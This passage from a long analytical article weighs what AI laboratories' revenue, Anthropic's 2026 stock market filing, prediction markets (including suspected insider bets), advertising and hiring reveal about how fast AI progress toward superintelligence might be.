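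The run rates have matched the accounts fairly well. Anthropic booked $11.56 billion in revenue between April and June, an annual rate of $46 billion, close to the figure it announced in May. But in the main filing for its stock market listing, published in October, the company left the space for its run rate blank (Kahawatungu, *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*, 2026).

In February, Amodei guessed that Anthropic's revenue growth would slow somewhat during 2026. It may not have slowed much over the whole year. Anthropic booked about $2.05 billion in the last quarter of 2025, so it needs about $20.5 billion in the last quarter of 2026 to grow tenfold. That is only 21% more than its third-quarter revenue. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), quotes someone who bet that the company's run rate would not grow tenfold in 2026 and now thinks he has about a 30% chance of winning.

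Anthropic's revenue has also far exceeded its reported plans. In December 2025, Patria.cz's *Anthropic plánuje v příštím roce IPO* cited a Financial Times report that the company was aiming for about $26 billion of revenue in 2026. It made $33.2 billion in the first nine months of that year. Either its managers were very surprised, or they gave investors a number they were confident of beating. In both cases, an outsider who took the plan as an informed forecast would have badly underestimated its revenue.

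### What else changes a laboratory's revenue

A laboratory's revenue depends on how much customers use AI, what they pay for it and which laboratory they buy it from. One laboratory's revenue can therefore grow much faster than the industry's. If total spending on AI quadrupled in a year while a laboratory's share rose from 10% to 25%, its revenue would grow tenfold. A forecaster who looked only at that laboratory would greatly overestimate how fast people were adopting AI.

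A laboratory's revenue growth can also slow without a slowdown in AI progress. Anthropic's revenue grew by 132% in the first quarter of 2026, 144% in the second and 47% in the third, according to Ekonomist's *Yapay zeka devi halka arz öncesi güncel finansal tablolarını açıkladı* (2026), which relays figures from CNBC. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic had a bad quarter because users disliked some of its new models and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra impressed them. If he is right, Anthropic's growth slowed partly because a competitor's AI had improved.

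Uptake explains some of the earlier growth. Kahawatungu reports that the number of customers paying Anthropic at least $100,000 a year rose from just over 950 in September 2025 to more than 11,900 a year later. Existing customers were also spending about nine times as much as the year before. They may have spent more because the models had become much more useful, or because large companies can take many months to roll out a product they have already decided to buy.

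Some revenue may come from a few unusual buyers. Business Today notes that two customers provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) raises the possibility that some of the demand comes from other AI developers that pay to use Anthropic's models and train their own systems on the answers. Nobody outside the company knows how much of the demand this represents.

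Price changes make revenue even harder to interpret. If a laboratory halves its prices and customers use twice as much AI, its revenue stays the same while AI's role in the economy grows. Forecasters can measure the pace of AI better with the whole industry's revenue than with one company's, and better still with both revenue and usage.

### What promised profits mean

At the end of 2025, Anthropic was on course to break even in two years, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). Patel told Amodei that this seemed odd, because Anthropic had promised investors profits from 2028, around the time it might have its "country of geniuses". He said that a company makes a profit when others can do more with its money than it can, and that a company with a country of geniuses should instead spend all its money on building a bigger one.

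Amodei answered that a laboratory's profits depend mostly on how well it predicts demand. In his simplified model, a laboratory spends $100 billion a year on computing power and plans to use half of it for research. The other half serves customers who pay $150 billion, so the laboratory makes $50 billion. If demand is lower than expected, the laboratory has more computing power for research but loses money, while higher demand increases its profit but leaves less for research. He added that the 2028 date was only Anthropic's best attempt at a forecast for investors, and that the company might make a profit in 2026 if revenue grew fast enough.

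Anthropic made a profit in the second quarter of 2026, as the model predicted, but a loss in the following quarter. The loss shows that the model is too simple, because a laboratory short of computing power can also rent more at a high price. Neither result is much evidence of whether Anthropic's managers expect a fast takeoff.

How a laboratory divides its computing power could be more informative. Patel argued that if AI research is speeding up and extra computing power speeds it up further, a laboratory should use well over half of its computing power for research and disregard profit. If a laboratory started turning away profitable customers to do more research, that would be real evidence that it expected large gains soon. Revenue and profit figures alone would not reveal this choice, since a laboratory that had simply lost customers could report similar ones.

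### Raising money before a takeoff

In May 2026, Anthropic raised $65 billion from private investors, who valued it at $965 billion. In November, the company and some existing shareholders sold about 980 million shares to the public for $83 each, raising $81.3 billion in the largest listing on record, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). A group of technology companies bought another $26 billion of shares privately.

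Managers could have reason to sell shares whether they expect a fast takeoff or slow progress. Anthropic received about $79.4 billion from the public sale, in exchange for about 7% of the company. If the company were worth $10 trillion two years later, those shares would be worth over $700 billion, so managers who were sure of this would want to sell as few shares as possible. But they might also believe that the company would reach that value only if it first bought more computing power than its rivals, in which case they would want the money immediately. Managers who expected slow progress would also have a reason to sell, because investors might be less enthusiastic later.

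OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that it would not list that year. *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* (2026) reports that he cited concerns about safety and said that even a 10% risk of AI causing human extinction by the end of the decade was unacceptable. Amodei had also called for the industry to slow down, but he went ahead with Anthropic's listing. Because two chief executives who both say that AI could soon be extremely dangerous made different decisions about when to sell shares, a listing is weak evidence of what a laboratory's managers expect.

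A large reserve of unspent cash is also weak evidence that a company isn't racing towards superintelligence. By the end of September, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion since it was founded and still had $131.8 billion. It can't buy data centres that nobody has built yet, and it needs reserves in case revenue falls short of its commitments.

AI laboratories need revenue to persuade investors to fund them. Amodei told Patel that a laboratory that used all its computing power for training and served no customers could not raise money or buy more computing power the next year. So even a laboratory that expects superintelligence within two years will build ordinary products and tell investors how well they sell.

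After Anthropic disclosed some of its finances at an investor event in October, some current and potential investors lowered their valuations of the company from about $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion within a week, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026). Because investors' reactions can change valuations this much, laboratories have a strong incentive to talk about customers, sales and costs, which investors know how to value, and less reason to discuss a takeoff that might make those figures irrelevant.

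### What Anthropic's listing documents say about the pace of AI

Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October and amended it a week later. A company must file this document before selling shares to the US public. Anthropic expects AI to "rapidly transform every sector of the global economy" and to have a greater impact than industrialisation or electricity, according to KJZZ's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026).

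Mowshowitz reads the document as a plan for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Anthropic calls this "closing the loop" and says it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds. This goal is more relevant to takeoff speed than anything in the company's accounts, because recursive self-improvement is the process that could drive a software-only takeoff. But a company can make self-improvement central to its strategy without expecting it to be fast.

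According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic also warns in the filing that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, and that AI systems could pass their flaws on to the models they help to build.

These warnings are weak evidence that Anthropic thinks a fast takeoff is likely. Jay Ritter, an expert on public listings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose many risks when they go public. They can be sued for leaving out a risk that later comes true, so they have good reason to include unlikely ones. The warnings do show that Anthropic considers a very fast pace possible enough to mention in a legal document, but Amodei makes a much stronger claim in interviews.

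Legal caution also affects the filing's statements about growth. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that Anthropic tells investors it does not expect revenue to keep growing at comparable rates. This is little evidence that AI is slowing down. Revenue had just grown about twelvefold in a year, which no company could keep up for long, so Anthropic would have to say much the same whether it expected a fast takeoff, a slow one or none.

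The company's contracts for computing power up to 2045 are also ambiguous. It may expect AI to be an important but fairly normal business for another 20 years. Or it may expect a takeoff before 2030 and regard the payments as trivial compared with what it would then be earning.

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down the danger of AI in the filing to sound as much like a normal company as possible. He also reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will not slow its development of advanced AI unless the whole industry does. However, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, Amodei said on the day of the listing that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, whatever the business or political pressure. The two statements may be compatible, but they give investors different impressions of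 how fast Anthropic will let its AI improve.

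## Prediction markets and trading by insiders

To learn about takeoff from a laboratory's accounts, forecasters have to infer what its managers believe from decisions the managers made for many reasons. Prediction markets seem more direct, because traders bet on a stated event. A "yes" contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, and a "no" contract does the opposite. If a "yes" contract costs 66 cents, traders seem to think the event has about a 66% chance of happening.

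### From a price to a probability

Someone who thinks the chance is 75% expects the contract to pay 75 cents on average, so they expect an average profit of 9 cents from buying it for 66. Such purchases push the price up, while people who think the event is less likely push it down by buying "no" contracts. The price settles where the money on the two sides balances, so people who bet more have more influence on it.

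The prices of "yes" and "no" usually add up to more than a dollar. In November 2026, Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* offered a contract on a valuation between $1.5 trillion and $1.75 trillion, at 68.3 cents for "yes" and 37.3 cents for "no". Since one of the two always pays a dollar, buying "no" for 37.3 cents is the same as selling "yes" for 62.7 cents. Polymarket displayed a probability of 65.5%, which is halfway between 62.7% and 68.3%. But a trader who put the chance anywhere between those two figures could not expect to profit from buying either side, so the prices did not support an estimate as precise as 65.5%.

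Polymarket and Kalshi take bets in real money, while Manifold's traders use play money. On Metaculus, forecasters submit their estimated probabilities or dates instead of trading, and the site combines these into a community forecast and awards points for accuracy. Real money gives traders a stronger reason to be right, but also a reason to avoid questions that take years to settle. Metaculus forecasters lose no money by waiting for a question to settle, but they may leave old forecasts unchanged for years.

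Most of the money traded on Kalshi and Polymarket has little to do with AI. In monthly figures reported by Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, sports made up 81% of trading on Kalshi and 37% on Polymarket.

### The AI questions nearest to takeoff

Some of the busiest AI markets are about which company is ahead. On 13 October 2026, Polymarket's traders gave Google a 70% chance of having the best AI model at the end of the month, Anthropic 23% and OpenAI less than 1%, according to *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場* (吳, 2026). These markets provide almost no information about takeoff speed, because the ranking could stay the same even if every laboratory's models became ten times as capable overnight.

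Other contracts are about when a company will announce that it has achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). One on Polymarket pays out if OpenAI or an official representative announces by 31 December 2026 that it "has created an artificial general intelligence". ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* put the contract's price at 12 cents in early June. Around the same time, Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027* counted 504 traders and $78,000 of trading since the contract opened.

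Kalshi has similar contracts for later dates, which pay out if OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI. In April 2026, Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* showed prices of 15% for an announcement before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. Taken at face value, these imply about a 13% chance in each year from 2027 to 2029 that OpenAI will make the announcement if it hasn't already.

These contracts don't define AGI, so traders are betting on what OpenAI will say. The company might announce AGI early for publicity, or avoid the term long after its models have transformed AI research.

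Metaculus has questions with more detailed terms, including one about the time between two milestones. These were some of the main questions and their latest available values:

| Question | What it measures | Forecast | Participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which company has the best AI model at the end of October 2026? (Polymarket) | Product ranking | Google, 70% (mid-October 2026) | $1.82 million traded on Anthropic alone in the June version |
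| Will OpenAI announce AGI by the end of 2026? (Polymarket) | Date of an announcement | 12% (June 2026) | $78,000 traded |
| When will the first weakly general AI arrive? (Metaculus) | Arrival date | 3 September 2027 (October 2026) | About 1,800 forecasters |
| When will the first general AI arrive? (Metaculus) | Arrival date | 8 November 2030 (October 2026) | About 1,900 forecasters |
| How many months from weakly general AI to superintelligent AI? (Metaculus) | Time between milestones | 28.1 months (October 2026) | 357 forecasters |

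The Metaculus figures are medians. Only the last row of the table measures anything like takeoff speed.

### Questions about the time between milestones

Forecasters on Metaculus have estimated the time from weak AGI to superintelligent AI in *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (casens, 2021). The median forecast was 42.2 months when the question had 283 forecasters, and had fallen to 29.9 months by mid-2025. It rose to almost 33 months that October, then fell to 28.1 a year later.

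Forecasters now expect a somewhat faster takeoff, but they remain extremely uncertain. The latest community forecast gives a 25% chance that the step takes less than eight and a half months and a 25% chance that it takes more than 117 months, or nearly ten years. The change in the median since 2025 is tiny compared with that range.

The official start of the transition may also come later than the actual one. Suppose AI becomes what most people would call "weakly general" in 2027, but nobody proves it meets Metaculus' detailed criteria until 2029. If superintelligent AI arrives in 2030, the official answer will be about one year, although the transition took three. Forecasters who expect a late official start might therefore predict a short gap without believing in a fast takeoff.

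In a play-money market on Manifold, traders bet on whether superintelligence will follow AGI within six months, with opinion polls rather than detailed criteria deciding when each has arrived. Each month, a poll asks users whether AGI exists, without defining it. The period begins in the first month that more people answer yes than no, and ends when a similar poll on superintelligence gets a majority. When the market opened, a third of respondents already thought that weak AGI existed. The result will measure how quickly Manifold's users change their minds, which could be much slower or faster than the technology changes.

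Contracts on arrival dates can't replace questions like these, even if traders price every date perfectly. In a hypothetical example, AGI is equally likely to arrive at the start of 2028 or 2030, and superintelligence at the start of 2030 or 2032. Takeoff might last two years whether AGI arrives in 2028 or 2030. But superintelligence might instead arrive in 2032 if AGI arrives in 2028, and in 2030 if AGI arrives in 2030, so takeoff would last either four years or no time at all. Every contract on a single arrival date would have the same price in both scenarios, so a forecaster couldn't use any combination of those prices to work out which was true.

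### Why few people correct a long-term price

A market price is a good forecast only if people can make money by correcting it, and they often can't on contracts that take years to settle.

Suppose a contract pays out in four years, the platform pays no interest, and everyone agrees that the event has a 5% chance of happening. Anyone who doesn't trade can earn a safe 4% a year elsewhere, which turns each dollar into 1.04⁴ ≈ $1.17 by the time the contract settles.

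A "yes" contract will pay 5 cents on average. To do better than the safe investment, a buyer must pay less than

5 ÷ 1.17 ≈ 4.3 cents

A "no" contract will pay 95 cents on average, so a buyer must pay less than

95 ÷ 1.17 ≈ 81.2 cents

This is possible only if "yes" costs more than 100 − 81.2 = 18.8 cents. At any "yes" price between about 4 and 19 cents, no trade is profitable, even though all the traders know the probability is 5%. The price could stay at 15 cents for months, and an outsider would think traders believed the event was three times as likely as they did.

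Interest on traders' holdings narrows this range. If the platform paid 4% a year on the money traders had spent on their contracts, the range would disappear. At 3%, it would still run from about 4.8 to 9 cents. A forecaster interpreting the price of a long-term contract therefore needs to compare the interest it pays with what traders could earn elsewhere.

The effect can be large for contracts with much less certain outcomes. Kalshi's contract on an announcement before 2030 had about 3.7 years to run when it cost 44 cents. If traders earned no interest on it and could get 4% elsewhere, a "yes" buyer would need to think the chance was above 51%, and a "no" buyer would need to think it was below 35%. Traders whose estimates fell between those figures would do better not to buy either side.

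Even when a profit is available, it may be too small to attract many traders. In June 2026, Polymarket's contract on OpenAI announcing AGI had only $9,139 of liquidity, which is roughly the money available to trade against, according to Struct. A well-informed trader could not have bought much before moving the price against themselves, so there was little reward for careful research. The equivalent contract for 2025 attracted $358,000 of trading from 1,000 people, according to Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2025*, and "yes" was trading at a tenth of a cent by the end.

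As with long-term bonds, people also have little reason to bet on an outcome that would make their winnings worthless.

### Arguments over what counts

Traders must also guess how the platform will interpret its rules. Polymarket's AGI contract relies mainly on official information from OpenAI, but its rules also mention a consensus of credible reporting. ClearMarket notes that the rules don't specify which source takes precedence if the two conflict. Polymarket settles the contract through UMA's Optimistic Oracle, where someone proposes a result that stands unless another person challenges it.

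An executive might say in an interview that OpenAI had "basically" built AGI, and traders could reasonably disagree about whether this counted as an announcement. For illustration, suppose a trader sees a 10% chance of a clear announcement and another 10% chance of an ambiguous one, which has an even chance of counting. Ignoring interest, they should value the contract at 15 cents, a third of which comes from ambiguity in the rules.

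Vague terms deter some people from betting. On Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, the result depended on whether industry experts agreed that weak AGI had arrived. One commenter wanted to bet on something similar but rejected those terms because they thought industry experts were biased.

Metaculus' precise criteria reduce this problem but create another, because an AI system could be extremely capable without anyone showing that it meets them all.

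### The moving date for weakly general AI

Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, an earlier version of the question on weakly general AI, requires a single system to be able to do four things:

- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation, of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize
- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd problems, which test whether a reader can work out what an ambiguous word refers to
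- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college admissions exam, using images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, with the equivalent of under 100 hours of play

The system must also be "unified" enough to, for example, explain its exam answers or report its progress in the game. A developer can settle the question by demonstrating such a system or by stating confidently and credibly that it has one.

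In July 2023, the median forecast was January 2026, around 25 years earlier than the forecast in early 2020, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* (2023). That date passed and the question is still open. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (2020) had a median of April 2027 in August 2025, and the question's author is Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested*, whose copy from that October shows the median six months later. These are the available medians for the two arrival dates:

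| When people made the forecast | Weakly general AI | First general AI |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | January 2026 | |
| August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | |
| October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

Between August 2025 and October 2026, the forecast date for weakly general AI moved later by more than four months, even though AI systems became much more capable. At first sight, forecasters seem to have lost some confidence in AI progress.

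But a forecast date can move later simply because time passes. In August 2025, forecasters gave a 25% chance that a system would meet the criteria before 9 January 2026 and a 50% chance that one would before 19 April 2027. That implies a chance of roughly 40% by late October 2026. Someone who learned only that no system had met the criteria by then should have ruled out the earlier dates and spread that probability across the later ones. This would have moved the median to around 2029, so September 2027 looks early by comparison.

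The calculation is not quite right, because a date in the past can still be the correct answer. Metaculus uses the date when developers first publicly described the winning system, even if judges only accept it later. In October 2026, the community forecast gave about a one in four chance to dates before 23 September 2026. Some forecasters may think that an existing system already qualifies, and others may not have updated an old forecast. If forecasters had not ruled out any past dates, the median would have stayed at April 2027. The actual change could therefore come from forecasters ruling out some of those dates, without any change in their view of AI progress.

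The question on the first general AI is better evidence of what forecasters believed. Its median date moved about two years and seven months earlier between October 2025 and October 2026. The passage of time had little effect on the median, because forecasters had given less than a 25% chance that general AI would arrive before October 2028. They seem to have become more optimistic about AI while hardly changing their date for a weaker kind of AI.

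The wording probably explains much of the difference. A laboratory that trains its models on a large part of the internet would struggle to show that they had seen fewer than ten SAT exams, and it has little commercial reason to work on an Atari game from the 1980s. One Manifold trader said they were betting against weak AGI by the end of 2025 because of the requirements for *Montezuma's Revenge* and a unified system. That is only one person's explanation, and a developer's statement could settle the question without most of this testing. But at least some traders gave a low probability because of the criteria, not because they had a low opinion of AI.

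The medians also seem inconsistent, because adding 28.1 months to September 2027 gives January 2030 for superintelligent AI, ten months before the median for the first general AI. It would be strange for superintelligence to arrive first. The mismatch arises partly because adding medians can give too early a date, as it would with Lifland's forecasts. The questions also had different respondents, and general AI must pass a test of robotic abilities that a superintelligent system running only on computers might fail.

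Metaculus' earlier record is mixed. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* found weak evidence that forecasters had expected more AI progress than occurred. The study is several years old, and it used forecasts from a quarter of the way through each question's life, when one group of AI questions typically had only 12 predictions. It is therefore not a good reason to assume that today's forecasts are too early.

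Even if forecasters knew exactly how to correct these dates, they would mostly learn about timelines rather than takeoff speed. The shorter gap between the median dates for weakly general and general AI could suggest a faster takeoff, but it could also be partly due to question wording that made the first date later.

### People who already know the answer

Some people who can bet on AI companies have much better information than other traders. In early December 2025, a handful of Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by 13 December. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, and four of the accounts made over $13,000 between them, according to The Information. The bets raised suspicions that the traders had private information, but a few successful bets can't prove it.

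In February 2026, WIRED reported that OpenAI had fired an employee over activity on prediction markets. According to the report, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, OpenAI's head of applications, Fidji Simo, told staff that the employee had used confidential company information in connection with sites such as Polymarket. OpenAI did not name the employee or say what they had bet on, so no public evidence links them to the GPT-5.2 trades.

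Polymarket's records show which accounts made each trade but not who owns them. Unusual Whales, a financial data company, searched these records for suspicious bets on OpenAI going back to March 2023. It flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts, based on factors such as the account's age, other trades and bet size. The bets concerned the release dates of GPT-5, the video generator Sora and OpenAI's web browser, and Sam Altman's status as chief executive. Two days after OpenAI's board removed Altman in November 2023, a new account bet that he would return, made over $16,000 and never traded again.

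In the most striking case, 13 accounts with no trading history bet a total of $309,486 on the correct outcome in the 40 hours before the browser launch. They probably weren't all lucky. Still, the 77 trades are suspicious, not proven insider trades. Estimating how many were innocent would require knowing how often equally new accounts made similar bets and lost.

According to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*, Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, has spoken favourably of people trading on better information because the chance of profit encourages them to reveal what they know. Kalshi bans insider trading. In the first investigation whose results it made public, it suspended an editor who worked for the YouTube creator MrBeast and had traded about $4,000 on markets related to him, GBH (2026) reported.

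### What insider trades can reveal

Astral Codex Ten argues that insider trading is bad for other traders but good for people who want accurate forecasts. This is often true for release dates. Suppose a contract that pays a dollar if a product launches by Friday costs 30 cents, and an employee knows that the launch will happen on Thursday. They can keep buying at almost any price below a dollar, and everyone else can see the price rise. The employee gets paid within days, so they give up almost no interest.

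Insider trading could also make prices less accurate over time. If ordinary traders keep losing to people who know the answer, they may stop trading or demand better prices, and the market will become thinner. But a market on a launch date might still be accurate in the last few days before the launch, when insiders are most likely to trade.

Insiders lose most of these advantages when they bet on takeoff speed. An employee can know a launch date because the company has already chosen it, but nobody at a laboratory can look up how long it will take to get from AGI to superintelligence. Employees may know that AI is speeding up their research, but they still have to guess whether the acceleration will continue.

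Insiders also lack a suitable contract to bet on. An employee who expected a very fast takeoff could bet that OpenAI would announce AGI by the end of 2026, but they would lose if takeoff began in 2027 or if OpenAI chose not to use the term. With so little money in that market, they would risk a well-paid job for a few thousand dollars. And if insiders did push the price up, outsiders couldn't tell whether the insiders knew about a breakthrough or a planned press release.

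A long series of release dates might be more informative. If a laboratory began releasing major models every month instead of every few months, AI might be speeding up its research. Insider trades could reveal each date slightly early, but anyone could learn it a few days later from the launch. More frequent releases would also be ambiguous evidence, since a laboratory can release models more often by making smaller improvements to each one.

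## Advertising, hiring and held-back models

Outsiders can see what AI laboratories sell, which jobs they advertise and which launches they cancel. In January 2026, OpenAI announced plans to test advertisements in ChatGPT. Axios' *DeepMind CEO "surprised" OpenAI moved so fast on ads* (2026) reported that Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, was "a little bit surprised" by the speed of the move. The same week, in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, Kantrowitz (2026) asked him about a joke that companies that depend on advertising must be nowhere close to AGI. Hassabis called such decisions "tells" and asked, if AGI was around the corner as Altman and others claimed, "why would you bother with ads then?"

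The writer and computer scientist Cal Newport had made the same argument in October 2025, after OpenAI launched Sora, an app for making and watching short AI-generated videos. O'Brien (2025) described the app as an attempt to win viewers from TikTok, YouTube and Instagram. In *Is Sora the Beginning of the End for OpenAI?*, Newport argued that a company that still expected its technology to soon run large parts of the economy would not be trying to sell advertising next to fake videos or considering offering erotica to adults. He concluded that OpenAI had realised its technology was not powerful enough to "deliver a new world all at once".

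The argument works best if it is about scarce resources, such as computing power, excellent researchers and managers' attention, rather than money. If a laboratory's managers thought superintelligence was two years away, they would value anything that brought it closer far more than commissions on users' purchases. Advertising takes time to become profitable and can lose a company its users' trust, which Hassabis considers the most important quality in an AI assistant. A laboratory that accepts the delay and the risk seems to expect an ordinary market to last for years.

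Hassabis runs a competitor whose parent company makes a lot of money from advertising, so he can afford to keep ads out of his chatbot. He also suggested a simpler explanation that week, telling Heath (2026), in *Google's AI boss*, that OpenAI might "need to make more revenue".

### Popst's reply

Matheus Popst wrote *If the superintelligence were near fallacy* to rebut this kind of argument. Like Amodei, he thinks laboratories need revenue to attract investors, most of whom find exponential progress hard to take seriously. If a chief executive tells investors that ChatGPT will take a cut of online shopping but hasn't built the shopping feature a year later, they will doubt that he can deliver anything.

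The AI Now Institute (2024), a research group critical of the industry, gives nearly the opposite account of how the boom began. It says companies, especially OpenAI, promoted a technology so powerful that people could ask it how to make money, and left the business model for later. Both accounts could be right about different stages. A few enthusiasts can supply a laboratory's first billions, but raising hundreds of billions also requires convincing investors who want to see sales.

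Popst estimates that the cost of building the most advanced models rises about tenfold every two years. Figures from the research organisation Epoch AI roughly support this. Its *Leading AI companies* puts annual growth in spending on computing power, including the cost of serving customers, at threefold for OpenAI and fourfold for Anthropic, which is ninefold and 16-fold over two years. Popst adds that laboratories' leaders distrust each other and believe that whoever builds superintelligence first will win everything. A laboratory that spent only its revenue would lose to one that persuaded investors to fund larger losses, so they all need investors.

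His other main point is that ordinary products are a cheap hedge. Here is an example with invented numbers. A product team costs $0.2 billion. It will be worth $10 billion if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, and nothing if superintelligence arrives soon. Even if managers see only a 10% chance that AI will be ordinary, the team is worth

0.10 × $10 billion = $1 billion

on average, five times its cost. It breaks even at a probability of 0.2 ÷ 10 = 2%. Managers who are 97% sure that superintelligence is near should therefore still build the product, and so should managers who think it is decades away. An outsider who sees the product launch learns only that the managers are not quite certain.

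But this calculation counts only money. Suppose that superintelligence would be worth $10 trillion to the laboratory that builds it first, and that the product takes enough computing power and attention away from research to lower the laboratory's chance of being first by 0.1 percentage points. If superintelligence is near, the product now costs the laboratory another $10 billion. With p as the probability that AI is ordinary, building it makes sense only if

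10p > 0.2 + 10 × (1 − p)

which requires p to be above 51%. A launch would then be strong evidence that managers did not expect superintelligence soon.

The disagreement is about whether a product uses resources that research is short of. Advertisements probably use few of these resources, because ChatGPT is already producing the answers they appear beside. Sora is better evidence for Newport's side, since video takes a lot of computing power. He notes that even people paying $20 a month could make only 50 low-resolution videos. Still, products that bring in revenue or investment can fund later research, which offsets some of the resources they use.

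Later events at OpenAI suggest that neither product was much evidence about the company's research. By October 2026, Epoch AI had found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month.

### What would count against near superintelligence

Popst can explain almost anything a laboratory does. He argues that a laboratory expecting superintelligence will sell advertising, buy start-ups, hire engineers and cut costs, much as an ordinary company would. If he is right, these acts are not evidence for or against superintelligence being near. Popst seems content with this, because he wants people to judge AI by benchmarks and by trying the best models themselves every six months.

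He would still find it hard to explain if a laboratory moved its best researchers and much of its computing power from research to consumer products while investors were still offering it money, or if it started paying dividends instead of training larger models. Popst's own list of sceptics' arguments includes Google selling and renting its AI chips to Anthropic, which is harder to explain than advertising. A company that thought the first superintelligence would win everything should hesitate to give a rival the scarcest thing it needs. Google has other reasons to do so, since it has also invested in Anthropic and can spend the proceeds on more chips, but those reasons have to outweigh a much larger disadvantage than OpenAI's reasons for selling advertisements do.

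Sceptics who count side projects as evidence against near superintelligence should also count dropping them as evidence for it. In March 2026, OpenAI was shelving side projects and combining its products into one desktop app, according to Dear Hueman's *OpenAI Plans to Nearly Double Staff to 8,000* (2026), which relays the Financial Times. This is weak evidence, because new business customers were choosing Anthropic three times as often as OpenAI, and any company in that position might concentrate on its main product.

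In practice, forecasters can infer little about takeoff speed from the products a company builds. If managers were certain that takeoff was coming, a business that takes three years to pay off would be worth building at the start of a ten-year takeoff but not a one-year takeoff. But if they have even a little doubt, it is worth building in either case as a hedge.

### Why Anthropic still hires engineers

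Amodei has said AI will take over coding first and then the broader work of software engineering. In spring 2026, Anthropic was advertising 434 engineering jobs with salaries of $320,000 to $405,000, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic CEO said ‘coding is going away’, now it’s hiring 434 engineers*. His critics took this to show that he didn't believe his own prediction.

At the top of that range, the 434 salaries would total about $176 million a year. By the third quarter, Anthropic was spending on computing power at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year, so the engineers could justify their pay even if they were useful only briefly, though their shares in the company would add to the cost.

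Anthropic may also want more engineers because of AI. In another example with invented numbers, a piece of work takes four hours of coding and one hour of deciding what to build and checking the result, so an engineer finishes eight pieces in a 40-hour week. If AI does all the coding, the same engineer can finish 40. If each piece is worth $1,000, the engineer's weekly output rises from $8,000 to $40,000, and the company has a good reason to hire more engineers as long as it has enough work worth doing. If it only needs 800 pieces a week, it can manage with 20 engineers instead of 100, or with none if AI learns to do the deciding and checking too.

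Hiring could keep rising until shortly before it collapsed. When a laboratory advertises for engineers, it shows that AI can't yet do everything they do, but not whether AI will need another six months or another ten years to learn the rest.

Some evidence suggests that people have become the bottleneck at Anthropic. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August the company's AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees spend about 22% of their time managing agents, more than twice the share a year earlier, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026). They also spend 20% more time in meetings, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic报告：AI重塑公司用工结构，初级技术岗招聘明显收缩* (2026).

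### Share of code and share of work

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its production codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025, according to the company's report *When AI builds itself*. The State of AI notes that people have misquoted the 80% figure as a claim about Anthropic's engineers. Claude's share had passed 90% by September, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*.

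Neither figure means that Claude does 80% or 90% of the work. Suppose coding takes 30% of an engineer's time, and AI does 80% of the coding. That saves 24% of the engineer's time, so they can do 1 ÷ 0.76 ≈ 1.3 times as much as before. If AI did all the coding, they could do about 1.4 times as much.

AI also makes code so easy to produce that people produce more of it. If engineers wrote as much by hand as before and Claude added four lines for each of theirs, Claude would write 80% of the code without saving them any typing. According to Business Standard's summary of Anthropic's stock market filing, each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 90% of that, the remaining 10% would still be more than 4.5 times as much code per engineer as in 2024. Claude's true share may be well above 90%, and the two figures may be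 based on different ways of counting code. The percentages therefore don't prove that engineers write less code by hand, though this is probably true, since Amodei says that they now let Claude write the code and then edit and review it.

Some of the extra code is for work that people would not otherwise have done. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and found that they were getting much more done and taking on tasks they had previously neglected. These tasks are presumably worth less on average than the ones engineers had already chosen to do, so 45 times as much code is unlikely to be worth 45 times as much. Wilmers and colleagues warn that more code isn't necessarily better code, though they found no sign of falling quality.

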